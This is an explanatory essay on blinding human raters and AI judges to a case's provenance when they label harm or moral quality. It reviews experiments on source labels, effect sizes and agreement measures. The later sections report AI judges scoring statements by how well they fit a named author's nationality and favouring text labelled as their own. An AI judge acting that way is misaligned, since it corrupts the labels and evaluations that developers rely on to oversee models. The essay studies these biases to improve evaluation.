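# Should annotators be blinded to case provenance when they make value-laden judgments?

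## What is being hidden when a rater is blinded?

Data annotators, or raters, label examples so that an AI system can learn from the labels or its developers can test it against them. Some labels record plain facts, such as whether a photograph contains a dog, while others record judgements about right and wrong, such as whether a chatbot's reply is harmful, a post offensive or an answer honest. Language models do some of the same work as AI judges. Each item to be labelled, or case, has a provenance, which includes the person or model that wrote it, the user it was written for, and any labels it has already received. Blinding a rater means hiding a chosen part of that provenance. People in medicine, peer review and forensic science have long used blinding, and have found that the judge sometimes needed the hidden fact.

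Take one case. A user tells a chat assistant that every talk with their father ends in criticism, and asks whether to cut him off. The assistant replies that nobody owes a parent a relationship, that ending contact is a healthy choice when each talk hurts, and that the user need not explain the decision to him. A rater has to score how harmful the reply is, from 1 (harmless) to 7 (very harmful). The company that collected the conversation also keeps a record about it:

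| Kind of provenance | Entry for this case |
|---|---|
| Author or model | Model B, the newer of the company's two assistants |
| Speaker's social identity | The user is a girl from a Catholic family |
| User and setting | She is 16 and lives with her father, her only guardian; she wrote from a general-purpose chat app |
| Real or synthetic origin | Real: the case comes from a dataset of conversations that users donated |
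| Experimental condition | Model B ran with an added instruction to sound warm |
| Intended label | The dataset's builders chose the case as an example of harmful advice |
| Earlier labels | One human rater gave it 2, an AI judge gave it 6 |

Author and social identity are separate entries because a rater can learn one without the other. A post with no name on it may still show that a Muslim or a pensioner wrote it. In this case the identity is the user's, since the assistant has none. The intended label and the earlier labels differ from everything else in the record because they are other people's answers to the question the rater is being asked. A source cue is anything on the rater's screen that states or suggests who produced the case. It need not be a field of the record, so a turn of phrase typical of Model B counts as one.

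### What the labels are for

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) describes how such labels are used. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of replies, developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict which reply raters prefer, and the assistant then learns to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization leaves out the reward model and trains the assistant on the comparisons. Safety classifiers such as Llama Guard, which sort safe text from unsafe, also learn from human labels, and benchmarks use human ratings as the correct answers. Even a small number of labels can matter a good deal, since about a thousand well-chosen examples can be enough to adapt a model to a specialized field.

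Suppose the raters trust Model B because it is new, and so score its replies as less harmful than they otherwise would. A benchmark built on those scores will make Model B look safer than it is. The effect on a reward model is harder to spot. Its input is only the text, not the name of the model that wrote it, so training will link the good scores to some other feature of Model B's replies, perhaps their warmth. The reward model will then give higher scores to warm replies from any model.

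A label is value-laden when a rater needs a norm, as well as the facts of the case, to decide it. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, distinguish the factual question of whether a school meal has a high sugar content from the normative question of whether it breaks the school's meal policy. Anyone can check the text of the assistant's reply to see whether it advises ending contact, but whether the reply is harmful also depends on what counts as harm and how much of it good advice may risk. A label can be a matter of opinion without being value-laden. For example, raters may disagree about how big a dog must be to count as "large" even when no norm is at stake.

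Words such as "rude" and "irresponsible", which philosophers call thick terms, describe and condemn at once. *NoRA* (2026), a benchmark about how to act in filmed everyday scenes, instructed its annotators to avoid such words wherever they could state the same information as something visible in the scene. The precaution is also relevant to provenance, because a rater who distrusts the source may read the reply as "reckless", and so partly judge it, before reaching the question about harm.

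### Who is kept from knowing what

Blinding was literal at first. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the companion to the current guideline for reporting randomised trials, describes how Benjamin Franklin blindfolded people so that they could not tell when he was applying mesmerism, a popular 18th-century cure. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* (Monaghan, Agudelo and colleagues, 2021) defines the wider, modern sense as withholding information that could influence a study's results from one or more of the parties involved. A claim of blinding therefore means little unless it specifies what was withheld and from whom. The paper counts up to 11 groups in a trial who could work blind. It also treats blinding as a matter of degree, since a study can benefit from hiding only some facts from only some groups.

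In labelling, the obvious person to blind is the rater, whose role is like that of the outcome assessor in a clinical trial. An AI judge can also fill this role, and leaving the name of the model being rated out of the prompt blinds the judge to that name. The analyst can be blinded too. An analyst who knows which scores belong to Model B can unintentionally favour it when deciding which raters to drop as careless and where "harmful" begins on the seven-point scale. Replacing model names with codes until the analysis is final prevents this.

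Authors can also work blind. Someone can write test questions without knowing which model will answer them, and someone can draft the paper before learning what the codes stand for. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which covers the protocols of randomised trials, includes manuscript writers among the groups that can work blind, though the CONSORT document describes the practice as uncommon and its value as disputed. According to the SPIRIT guidance, the people who assess outcomes can often stay blind even when patients and carers cannot avoid knowing the treatment. Likewise, raters need not know that they are judging Model B, even though the engineers who run it do.

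Because so many combinations are possible, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* advises authors not to write "double blind" without defining it, and to report the blinding status of each group. Labelling protocols should be equally specific. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026), which concerns how language models write a user's next message, annotators saw the conversation and the generated message, but not the model's name, the dataset information, the reference message or anything from the AI judge. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026), on AI agents that keep a memory of their users, human annotators saw the user's true profile, but one of the AI judges did not. If that judge and the humans disagree, the cause may be a difference in judgment or only a difference in the information they had.

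Random assignment is separate from blinding. It determines which rater gets which case, or which of two replies appears first, and so tends to make the groups alike at the outset, but it doesn't stop a rater who can read "Model B" from treating that reply differently. In the evaluation in *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (2026), human raters and an AI judge compared pairs of supportive replies without system names, with the order of each pair shuffled. If the new system's reply had always come second, raters could have identified it by its position.

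Clinical trials also use allocation concealment, which keeps the next assignment secret from the people who enrol patients. It ends when the patient is assigned, which is when blinding begins. A labelling project needs something similar if a manager can see that the next case comes from Model B and decide to skip it.

Removing personal data also differs from blinding, because it protects the user rather than the label. A privacy team might delete the girl's name and town from the conversation but leave "Model B" visible, so the rater would not be blinded to the model. Blinding keeps the record whole, because someone else holds the hidden field and can reveal it later, whereas deletion for privacy is usually permanent. The two overlap on the user's profile, where a privacy rule that removes her age can take away a fact the rater needed.

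### The label target

Whether the rater needed the hidden information depends on what the label should measure (the label target). "How harmful is this reply?" doesn't specify that. It could mean how badly the wording alone breaches the company's rule against urging users to end a family relationship, or how much harm sending this reply to this girl is likely to do her.

The norm raters apply can also vary. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish annotation that surveys raters' own beliefs ("Do you personally feel this post is hateful?") from annotation that applies one belief written in guidelines ("Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?"). They want dataset builders to openly choose one. Without that choice, the labels are neither a clear record of raters' opinions nor a consistent application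 of a rule.

A fact is task-relevant information if it should change the label, given the target. The test is to change only that fact and ask whether a rater who applied the norm perfectly would give a different label. Suppose the target is the act. If the user were 35 with her own home, ending contact with a hurtful father might do her little harm, and a score of 2 would be defensible. But she is 16 and he is her only guardian, so following the same advice would mean breaking with the person who houses and feeds her, and a 5 or 6 seems more accurate. Her age should therefore change the label. If Model A had written the same reply, the girl would have read the same advice in the same situation, at the same risk, so the model's name should not change the label. If the target were the wording alone, her age should not change the label either.

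The model's name might still help a rater guess. If most of Model B's past replies to teenagers were harmful, a rater in doubt would be right more often by marking the next one harmful too. The name is then evidence about the label but not a reason for it. The scores are meant to measure how harmful Model B's replies are, and they can't test the model's reputation if raters relied on that reputation to assign them. Earlier labels raise the same problem. They may well be right, but a second rater who relies on the first rater's 2 isn't making an independent judgment.

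Raters can also lack task-relevant facts even when nobody has blinded them. Jafari and colleagues point out that the same reply about mental health may help one user and harm another because of characteristics the evaluator cannot observe. A clinician would have the patient's posture and history, while the rater has only text. Choosing which fields to show is a separate design problem, which designers can take up only after deciding what raters should judge.

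### How large is a difference?

Researchers studying blinding often try to measure a source effect, which is the change in a label when a source is named but the case stays the same. A few measures recur, and the figures that illustrate them here are invented.

Suppose one group of raters sees the reply without a source and gives it 3.0 on average, while another group is told that an AI wrote it and gives it 3.6. Whether that 0.6-point gap is large depends on how much the ratings vary within each group. The standardized mean difference divides the gap by the standard deviation, which measures that variation. If the standard deviation is 1.5, the result is 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.4. A 10-point gap on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25 also gives 0.4, so reviewers can pool the two studies. Cochrane, which publishes a handbook on reviewing medical trials, cautions that the method assumes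 standard deviations differ between studies because the scales differ, not because the people do. If the raters had been a like-minded group with a standard deviation of 0.75, the same 0.6-point gap would have given 0.8.

For yes-or-no labels, the usual measure is the odds ratio. Odds are the number of cases with an outcome divided by the number without it. If 20 of 100 raters call the reply harmful when they see no source, the odds are 20/80, or 0.25. If 40 of 100 do so when they see one, the odds are 40/60, or about 0.67. The odds ratio is 0.67 / 0.25, or about 2.7, where 1 would mean no difference. The share of raters only doubled, so 2.7 does not mean "2.7 times as likely". Cochrane warns that this misreading is common and overstates effects, most of all when the outcome is frequent. When the outcome is rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two shares. For example, a rise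 from 2 raters in 100 to 4 gives an odds ratio of 2.04.

Agreement between raters needs a correction for luck. Two raters each label 100 replies, each calls 10 of them harmful, and they coincide on 5 of those. They disagree on 10 replies and agree on 90, which sounds impressive. But two people who each said "harmful" at random one time in ten would agree on 82 replies on average (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82). Cohen's kappa, in the form that *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* sets out, takes the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible beyond chance:

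κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If each rater had called half the replies harmful and they had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.80. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. Fleiss' kappa works for more than two raters, and Krippendorff's alpha can also handle ordered scales.

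High agreement doesn't prove that labels are good. Röttger and colleagues note that when a task invites personal opinion, agreement figures can at best measure how subjective the task is. We also can't tell from these figures why raters agree. Two raters who both saw the AI judge's score of 6 before scoring the reply may give it a 6 for that reason alone, and their kappa will be high.

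## Do people judge moral text differently when told who wrote it?

Suppose raters compare two replies to the girl who asked about her father, one labelled as a counsellor's and the other as an AI's, and they score the AI's reply lower. They may distrust AI, or the counsellor may have written a better reply. An experimenter can separate these explanations by showing each reply to some raters with an AI label and to others with a human label, so that some of the labels are false. The source effect is the difference in scores when the same reply carries different labels, while comparing the two replies under one label shows the effect of the true source, meaning the writing itself.

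Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, collected 16,200 choices between human and AI texts from workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. The texts had correct labels, swapped labels or no labels. In one task, the workers chose the more readable of two encyclopedia paragraphs, a human original and an AI's rephrasing of it. Without labels, they chose the human paragraph 49% of the time, and half of them were wrong when they guessed which one a human had written. They chose the human paragraph 65% of the time with correct labels and 32% with swapped labels, so the odds of choosing it were about four times higher when it was correctly labelled. News summaries and persuasive essays gave similar results. However, the workers judged readability, clarity and persuasiveness, not moral questions.

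### Relationship advice under true and false labels

Relationship advice is closer to the girl's case. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) used 100 short pieces of advice to a friend facing a possible break-up. People wrote half of them and OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the other half. The researchers chose the texts that earlier readers had found most human-sounding, to keep differences in style small. Each participant read five texts and rated four statements about each on a scale from 1 to 5. One statement was about overall quality (whether the participant would be satisfied with the advice). The other three were about whether the author seemed to detect the friend's emotional state (cognitive empathy), to feel something similar (emotional empathy), and to be motivated to engage with the friend (motivational empathy).

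In their first experiment, which had 641 participants after exclusions, each person saw a human label, an AI label or no label. GPT-4's advice scored higher on quality, with a standardized mean difference (d) of 0.41, and the label made no significant difference. But the researchers had to exclude 288 of the original 931 participants for failing to recall correctly what the instructions said about authorship, and they suspected that the label had been too easy to miss.

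They repeated the experiment with a label that was hard to overlook, placing it on every page next to an icon of a person or a robot, and dropped the unlabelled group. The 500 participants who remained after exclusions rated the quality of GPT-4's advice 4.05 on average and the human advice 3.46, a true-source effect of d = 0.53 in favour of the AI text. They rated advice labelled as human 3.91 and advice labelled as AI 3.60, a label effect of d = 0.26 against the AI label.

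These two effects did not interact significantly, so we can roughly add them. AI advice with an AI label then comes out 0.27 higher (0.53 − 0.26) than human advice with a human label, so honest labels halve the AI's lead. If the labels were swapped, the lead would grow to 0.79. A researcher who tested only honestly labelled texts would have found the 0.27 difference, but could not have known that it combined a 0.53 advantage for the AI's advice with a 0.26 penalty for the AI label.

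The label could therefore also change which text wins if the real difference between them were smaller than 0.26. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) report a close contest in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*. Participants chose between advice from GPT-4 and advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah on dilemmas from his *New York Times* column, The Ethicist. They chose Appiah's advice 46.3% of the time when the sources were hidden and 53.2% of the time when they were shown. The labels were all true, but both groups chose between the same pairs of texts, so the labels are the likely reason that the narrow majority switched from GPT-4 to Appiah.

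In the break-up experiment, the label's effect depended on the kind of empathy being rated. GPT-4's advice scored higher on cognitive and motivational empathy, and the label had no significant effect on either. The true source made no difference to ratings of emotional empathy, but the AI label lowered them by d = 0.21. Readers can find evidence in the text that its author understood a feeling, but whether the author felt something similar depends on who the author is, and many people doubt that an AI feels anything. The label may therefore be relevant to judging emotional empathy, in which case the lower score isn't a bias.

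### Less authority, more plausibility

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, found that the same label could lower one rating and raise another. In May 2023 they asked participants whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge, killing him, if his body will stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people. Before answering, participants read advice for or against pushing, with or without an argument. All of the advice came from ChatGPT, but half the participants were told it came from "a moral advisor". The analysis covers the 1,269 people who could later say who had advised them and what the advice was.

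People who followed advice that came with an argument then rated their advisor's moral authority and the advice's plausibility on scales from 0 to 6. Those who thought the advice came from ChatGPT gave their advisor less moral authority (2.79 against 3.19) but found the advice more plausible (4.31 against 3.79). The pattern was the same when the advice came without an argument. The advice was identical, so its content can't explain the difference in plausibility. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people were justifying a decision they had already made. Someone who has followed a source with little moral authority can't appeal to that authority, and so may credit the advice instead.

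Selection could also explain this result. The ratings cover only people who followed the advice, and the label may have influenced who did. If people needed more convincing to follow a chatbot, those who followed it would be the ones who had found its advice especially plausible. Although random assignment made the groups alike at the start, the followers in each group may have differed.

The label hardly affected the moral verdicts. Among participants who read an argument for pushing, 75% of the moral advisor's group and 70% of ChatGPT's group said that pushing was right. Among those who read an argument against it, 18% and 27% did. The advice had a large effect, but the differences between the two advisors weren't statistically significant. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisors in military decisions, participants often refused to credit a machine whose advice matched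 their own thinking. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer."

### What blinded raters preferred

Early evidence suggested that people don't dislike how AI writes about morality, which makes a penalty for the AI label harder to explain. In 2000, Allen and colleagues proposed a Moral Turing Test, in which judges try to tell a machine's moral discourse from a human's, and a comparative version, in which they say whose is better. *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) tried a form of both on 286 US adults. Participants read ten pairs of short passages on why an act, such as robbing a man at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, was or wasn't wrong. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair, and the other was among the best that the researchers had collected from 68 philosophy undergraduates.

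The researchers did not at first tell participants that a computer was involved, and only seven suspected it. Participants preferred GPT-4's passages overall, agreeing with them more and judging their author more virtuous, fair and trustworthy, though not more compassionate. The researchers then revealed that a computer had written one passage in each pair and asked which one. About 80% of participants were right more than half the time, and accuracy on individual pairs ranged from 58% to 82%. Many mentioned differences in word choice and length. Omitting the source had therefore kept most of them from suspecting AI, but most could detect it once they had a reason to look.

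The experiment shows that people can prefer an AI's moral writing when they think a human wrote it. It did not measure the effect of labels, since no passage carried one. We can also learn little about current systems from the size of the preference, because the experiment compared writing by GPT-4, now an old model, with writing by students.

In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) asked 230 people to guess whether a human or an AI had written each justification of a choice, and to say whether they agreed with it. Participants agreed less when they believed that the author was an AI, whether or not it was. This may be a source effect, but the researchers did not assign the beliefs, so participants may instead have decided that a human must have written the justifications they agreed with. Their 2024 preprint, *The Moral Turing Test*, raises this possibility.

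Research on poetry makes that explanation more credible. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reanalysed 2,300 judgments by people who had rated how good each poem was before being asked whether a human or an AI wrote it. People tended to credit humans with the poems they liked. Comparing raters' labels according to their guesses about the source therefore won't show how much the source influenced them. To measure that, researchers have to randomly assign what raters are told about the source.

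### Why the results disagree

Some experiments that did assign labels at random found little effect. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) had 254 people each read one of two very short stories, both written by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a human author's name, an AI author's name or no author line. On a combined seven-point scale for creativity, enjoyment, originality and willingness to recommend, ratings averaged 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label. None of the differences was statistically significant. Participants had noticed the label, because they guessed that the story took 148 minutes to write when it was credited to a human and 6 minutes when it was credited to Claude.

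*How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) found that false source labels raised some ratings of advice but not others. The 285 participants read advice with the same facts, figures and reasoning, written in the style of an AI assistant, a financial planner or an online forum. AI-style advice with a false, non-AI label was rated higher than the same advice with no label for overall quality and for how well it fitted the person's situation (d = 0.42 for each). The other eight ratings, including trust and readability, did not rise. Correct labels also raised the rating for fit, by 0.40, so part of that gain may come from having any label.

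Sample size accounts for some of the disagreement. The gap between human and AI labels in the fiction experiment is d = 0.14, calculated from the reported averages and standard deviations. With only about 80 people per label, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects compatible with the data) runs from about −0.17 to 0.45. The effect of 0.26 from the break-up experiment is well within that range. Todasco and Cesare say they could detect medium effects but not small ones. An experimenter needs about 230 people per label, each giving one rating, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.26. The fiction result is therefore weak evidence that labels don't matter, and it doesn't contradict the break-up result.

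An average can also hide differences between people. In the fiction experiment, people with a low opinion of AI were more willing to recommend the story when it was labelled human-written than when it was labelled AI-written, but people who liked AI showed no such difference. A labelling team of AI enthusiasts might therefore show a smaller source effect than a team of sceptics.

The effect of a label may also depend on the type of text, although fiction doesn't seem to be exempt. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes a series of experiments in which an AI label lowered ratings of creative writing, a drop best explained by perceived authenticity. The text's quality may matter too. *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) found that people rated comments containing logical fallacies as more logical with a human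 label (3.35 out of 5) than with an AI label (2.53) or no label (2.40), while their ratings of sound comments barely changed. If the same holds for judgments of harm, labels would most affect ratings of the bad replies that safety raters are meant to catch.

Then there is the wording, which differed a good deal between experiments:

| Experiment | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | "Human Generated" | "AI Generated" |
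| Festor and colleagues | Written by a human | Generated by AI |
| Krügel and colleagues | A moral advisor | ChatGPT, "an AI-powered chatbot" |
| Todasco and Cesare | J. Taylor, "an American short fiction writer" | Claude, "an AI system specialized in creative writing" |
| Kapadia and colleagues | Certified financial planner, or online community forum | AI financial assistant |

A "moral advisor" and a "certified financial planner" are both human and expert, so comparing them with an AI varies both traits at once. Kapadia and colleagues saw the clearest gains when AI-style advice carried the expert's label, which suggests that expertise accounted for some of the effect. J. Taylor is a stranger with no particular reputation, while Claude's label describes it as a specialist. Layout may also have contributed to the large effect on the crowdsourcing site, where workers saw both labels side by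 side and had to choose. When two paragraphs are equally readable, the label is an easy way to break the tie.

Blinded raters see no label, so the decision to blind them depends more on how people score unlabelled text than on how human and AI labels compare. Results for unlabelled text differ between experiments. In the first break-up experiment, unlabelled advice scored almost the same as advice with a human label, as expected if readers assume a human author. Unlabelled fallacies scored about the same as fallacies with an AI label, and unlabelled stories scored lower on average than stories with any label. Removing an AI label might therefore raise a score, lower it or leave it unchanged.

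### Labels for harm and wrongness

Most of these participants judged whether a text was good, whereas a safety rater judges whether it is harmful. These judgments can differ, because a fluent, sympathetic reply may persuade a 16-year-old to break with her only guardian, while a clumsy one may do no harm. We therefore can't assume that a penalty on quality carries over to harm. Two questions in the financial-advice experiment were fairly close to a safety label. They asked how likely the advice was to cause financial harm and how likely it was to mislead a person who knew little about money. Kapadia and colleagues report no significant effect of the labels on either. Writing style did have an effect, as participants thought advice in the planner's style was less likely to do harm than advice in the AI's style (d = 0.27).

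The most direct test of a safety label comes from *ToxiGen* (2022), a dataset of statements about minority groups written by the language model GPT-3. For each of 792 statements, three annotators guessed whether a human or an AI had written it, then scored from 1 to 5 how harmful it would be if an AI had written it and if a human had. The researchers expected people to hold the two to different standards, but the scores did not differ significantly. One statement, which said that an article on LGBTQ+ issues need not mention trans people, averaged 4.0 for an AI author and 4.3 for a human one.

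This is useful evidence, but the method probably made a difference hard to find. The same person answered both questions about the same statement, and anyone who had just given a 4 might repeat it for consistency. The annotators were also imagining an author, without necessarily believing that author had written the statement. For 90.5% of the statements, most annotators thought a human was responsible, so the question about an AI author was usually hypothetical. The builders then used the higher of the two harm scores to classify each statement as toxic or not, so any difference between the two standards would have affected the final labels without being visible in them.

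Other experiments test moral judgments of acts rather than texts. In *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, participants judged the same behaviour in a dilemma by either a human or an AI. They rated it less moral when the AI did it (53 versus 62), but not significantly less permissible or more wrong. The wording of a moral question may therefore determine whether a source effect appears. Annotators asked "Is this reply morally sound?" might be more influenced by knowing the source than annotators asked "Is this reply permissible?"

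Raters may also be judging the person behind a text. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) showed people a message from a fictional friend, with or without a note that AI had helped to write it. They asked how likely a warm person and a cold person would each be to write such a message, and compared the two answers to measure what the message revealed about the sender. An apology was stronger evidence of warmth without the note than with it, and a message blaming the reader was stronger evidence of coldness. In a follow-up, the note made people who sent thanks or apologies seem less warm, but not people who bragged or blamed. So a note about AI weakens what the words reveal about the sender, which could work in the sender's favour when the message is hostile.

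The effect of AI use on blame can also vary by country. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* describes a blogger, Robin, whose post was full of harmful disinformation. Whether Robin had used a language model affected how much people in the United Kingdom blamed Robin. The effect was borderline in China and not significant in the United States or Singapore. However, Robin's responsibility and the post's harmfulness are separate things to label, and a person could reasonably let the use of AI change their judgment of one but not the other.

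That leaves very little evidence about safety labels themselves. All these experiments compare humans with AI, or writing with and without AI help, whereas a team that evaluates chatbots usually tells its raters that every reply comes from an AI. Such a team needs to know whether raters score "Model B" more leniently than "Model A", or are more lenient towards a conversation they believe is synthetic. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned those descriptions to the same replies and then asked trained raters about harm. One would not be hard to run. If the effect were as large as in the break-up experiment, about 230 raters per description would be enough, or fewer if each scored several replies.

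## Do AI judges react to source labels as people do?

Leaving the source out of an AI judge's prompt is easier than keeping it from a team of people. But the prompt can still include the source by accident, in a username or file name. It can also accidentally include an earlier score, which the judge may anchor on. Removing these details would be unnecessary if AI judges ignored them.

*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) found that source labels affect how AI judges score statements. Four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, Deepseek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral) each wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 contested topics, such as lockdowns, healthcare systems and Taiwan's sovereignty. Each model then scored how much it agreed with all 4,800 statements, from 0 to 100%, under ten source conditions: no stated source, "a person",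 a person from China, France or the United States, an unspecified language model, or one of the four models by name. This produced 192,000 scores.

When no source was given, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of judge and writer. The main exception among the topics was Taiwan, where Deepseek Reasoner's agreement with Grok 2's statements averaged only 56%. The scores were high partly because language models tend to write moderate positions that other models can accept. With scores this high, a source label can lower agreement much more than it can raise it.

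Calling the author "a person" or a language model changed average agreement by less than one percentage point. Nationality had a much larger effect, and all four judges agreed less with statements credited to "a person from China" than they did when blind to the source. Deepseek Reasoner's agreement dropped the most, by 6.2 points, even though a Chinese company makes it. On international politics, its agreement fell by 24 points and Grok 2's by 14. Agreement fell by less than 5 points for o3-mini and Mistral, and Mistral's drop was not statistically significant.

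The judges' explanations suggest that they marked statements down for not fitting the named author, rather than out of general hostility to Chinese authors. Deepseek Reasoner put its agreement with one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence at 85% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China", on the grounds that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. Grok 2 similarly cut its agreement with a call for universal public healthcare from 95% to 0% when the call came from an American. Germani and Spitale argue that the models judged each statement against the view they expected its named author to hold. If so, the label led them to assess whether the statement suited the speaker instead of whether it was right. An AI judge that knows the girl in our example comes from a Catholic family could make the same mistake, and score how well the reply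 fits Catholic teaching instead of how much harm it may do her.

### Preferring one's own text

Suppose the company uses Model B to score replies from both of its assistants, and Model B's own replies score higher. They may be better, or Model B may favour them because they are its own, which researchers call self-preference. Two proposed explanations are that judges give higher scores to wording they find predictable and that models can recognise their own writing. Neither explanation requires a label, so hiding the model's name would not remove the bias. Reacting to a label is a different effect, in which naming an author in the prompt changes the score, whether or not the name is correct.

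In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) separated the two by giving judges material without any writing style. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles, and repeated the task 30 times. Because the wording was fixed, only the choice of ingredients could reveal which model had made a selection. A simple classifier identified the right model 51% of the time, against 10% by chance.

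The same ten models then scored all 300 selections, without labels, from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities. Seven of them gave their own selections higher scores on average. Kimi K2.6 had the widest gap, with 4.88 for its own selections and 3.79 for the rest, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. To allow for this, the researchers fitted a statistical model that treats each score as a sum:

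score = baseline + self-preference + judge's leniency + selecting model's quality + this selection's quality

The self-preference term, which applies only when a judge scores its own selection, was 0.18 points with all ten judges. It fell to 0.003 without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which had hardly distinguished between selections, putting at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores. An analysis that kept all ten judges and let self-preference vary between them also found no significant average effect. Self-preference differed widely between judges, though, so some may still be biased towards their own selections.

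Labels had a clearer effect. For each judge, Chae and colleagues paired selections of its own with other models' selections that it had scored almost identically. They then showed the judge every selection under two labels, "your own selection" and "another language model". Selections scored 0.43 points higher under the "own" label than under the "other" label, while their true origin made a difference of only 0.02. All ten judges favoured the "own" label. Compared with their blind scores, six raised the selections labelled as their own and lowered the others. For Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, only the increase was reliable, and for GPT-5.5, only the decrease. Llama 4 Maverick lowered both, but lowered the "other" selections more.

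Labeling work as a judge's own can raise its scores on one criterion and lower them on another. When the researchers repeated the test on AI-written research proposals, the "own" label raised novelty scores by 0.24 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. A safety team that asks one judge about both helpfulness and harm therefore can't assume that a label will move both scores in the same direction.

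Germani and Spitale had found that three of their four judges agreed less with statements labeled as their own. The labels named the models, so a judge could also react to a model's reputation. Deepseek Reasoner's agreement with a Grok 2 statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 50% to 0% when the statement was labeled as Deepseek Reasoner's own, and the model cited the One-China policy. Chae and colleagues left out the names to measure the effect of "own" and "other" alone.

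### A name in the file name

Most evaluation prompts identify the author less plainly than these experiments did. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) tested a much weaker cue, the file name, on three recent models: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. The models scored the writing quality of four documents by Popov from 0 to 10. Only the file name changed, for example from "Document.md" to "Document_from_Claude.md" or "Document_from_Chen.md". Each model scored every combination of document and file name 152 times.

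The average shifts were small and differed in direction between judges. GPT-6.1 Sol scored documents 0.09 points lower under the names of AI systems than under a neutral name or "Sergey", and Gemini 4 Argon scored them 0.20 points lower, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored them 0.12 points higher. The shifts on single documents were often several times larger. With "Claude" in the file name instead of a rival's name, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored an answer to an economics exam question 0.75 points higher and an extract from a popular book 0.56 points lower. Since the judges' scores ranged only from 2.5 to 6.8, such differences could easily change how documents rank.

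Four documents are too few to show whether this was typical, so Popov had the three companies' models write 90 texts and tested eight file names on each. All three judges scored texts lower under AI names than under human names, by 0.11 to 0.13 points. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, a little over 60% of the variation due to labels was the same from text to text. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, only 18% was, and the rest depended on the particular pairing of label and text, so a developer couldn't correct its scores by adding a fixed amount to every text with an AI name.

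The 90 texts also show that blinding can leave self-preference in place. Under the neutral file name, GPT-6.1 Sol scored its own family's texts 0.34 points higher than expected from its general leniency and the texts' general quality, and Gemini 4 Argon scored its own family's 0.55 higher. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its own family's 0.28 lower. Correctly naming the judge's own family in the file name raised scores by at most 0.16 points compared with naming a rival. Self-preference was therefore larger than the label effect in two judges, whereas Chae and colleagues found no self-preference on average when there was no prose to judge. This may be because ordinary text has a style that a judge can recognise or like.

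The effect of a label can also depend on how the text reaches the judge. Popov put the file name in the prompt because the service that relayed the requests removed the names of uploaded files. In a small extra test with the exam answer and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the "Claude" label raised the score by 0.69 points when presented this way. It had almost no effect when Anthropic's own software passed on the text, and it lowered the score by 0.28 points when the judge opened an uploaded file. The test used only one document and one model, but it suggests that a bias measured in a test prompt may not carry over to a working system.

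### People and models on the same task

To find out whether AI judges react more strongly than people do, researchers have to give both the same texts, labels and question. Three teams did so, and got three different answers:

| Experiment | Judgment | Effect of the label on people | Effect on AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haverals and Martin | Which passage better fits a literary style | 13.7 percentage points | 34.3 percentage points |
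| Nahar and colleagues | How logical a fallacious comment is, from 1 to 5 | 0.82 points | No significant difference between labels |
| Sun and colleagues | How far to trust a health answer, from 1 to 5 | 0.13 points | Human label scored higher by all eight models |

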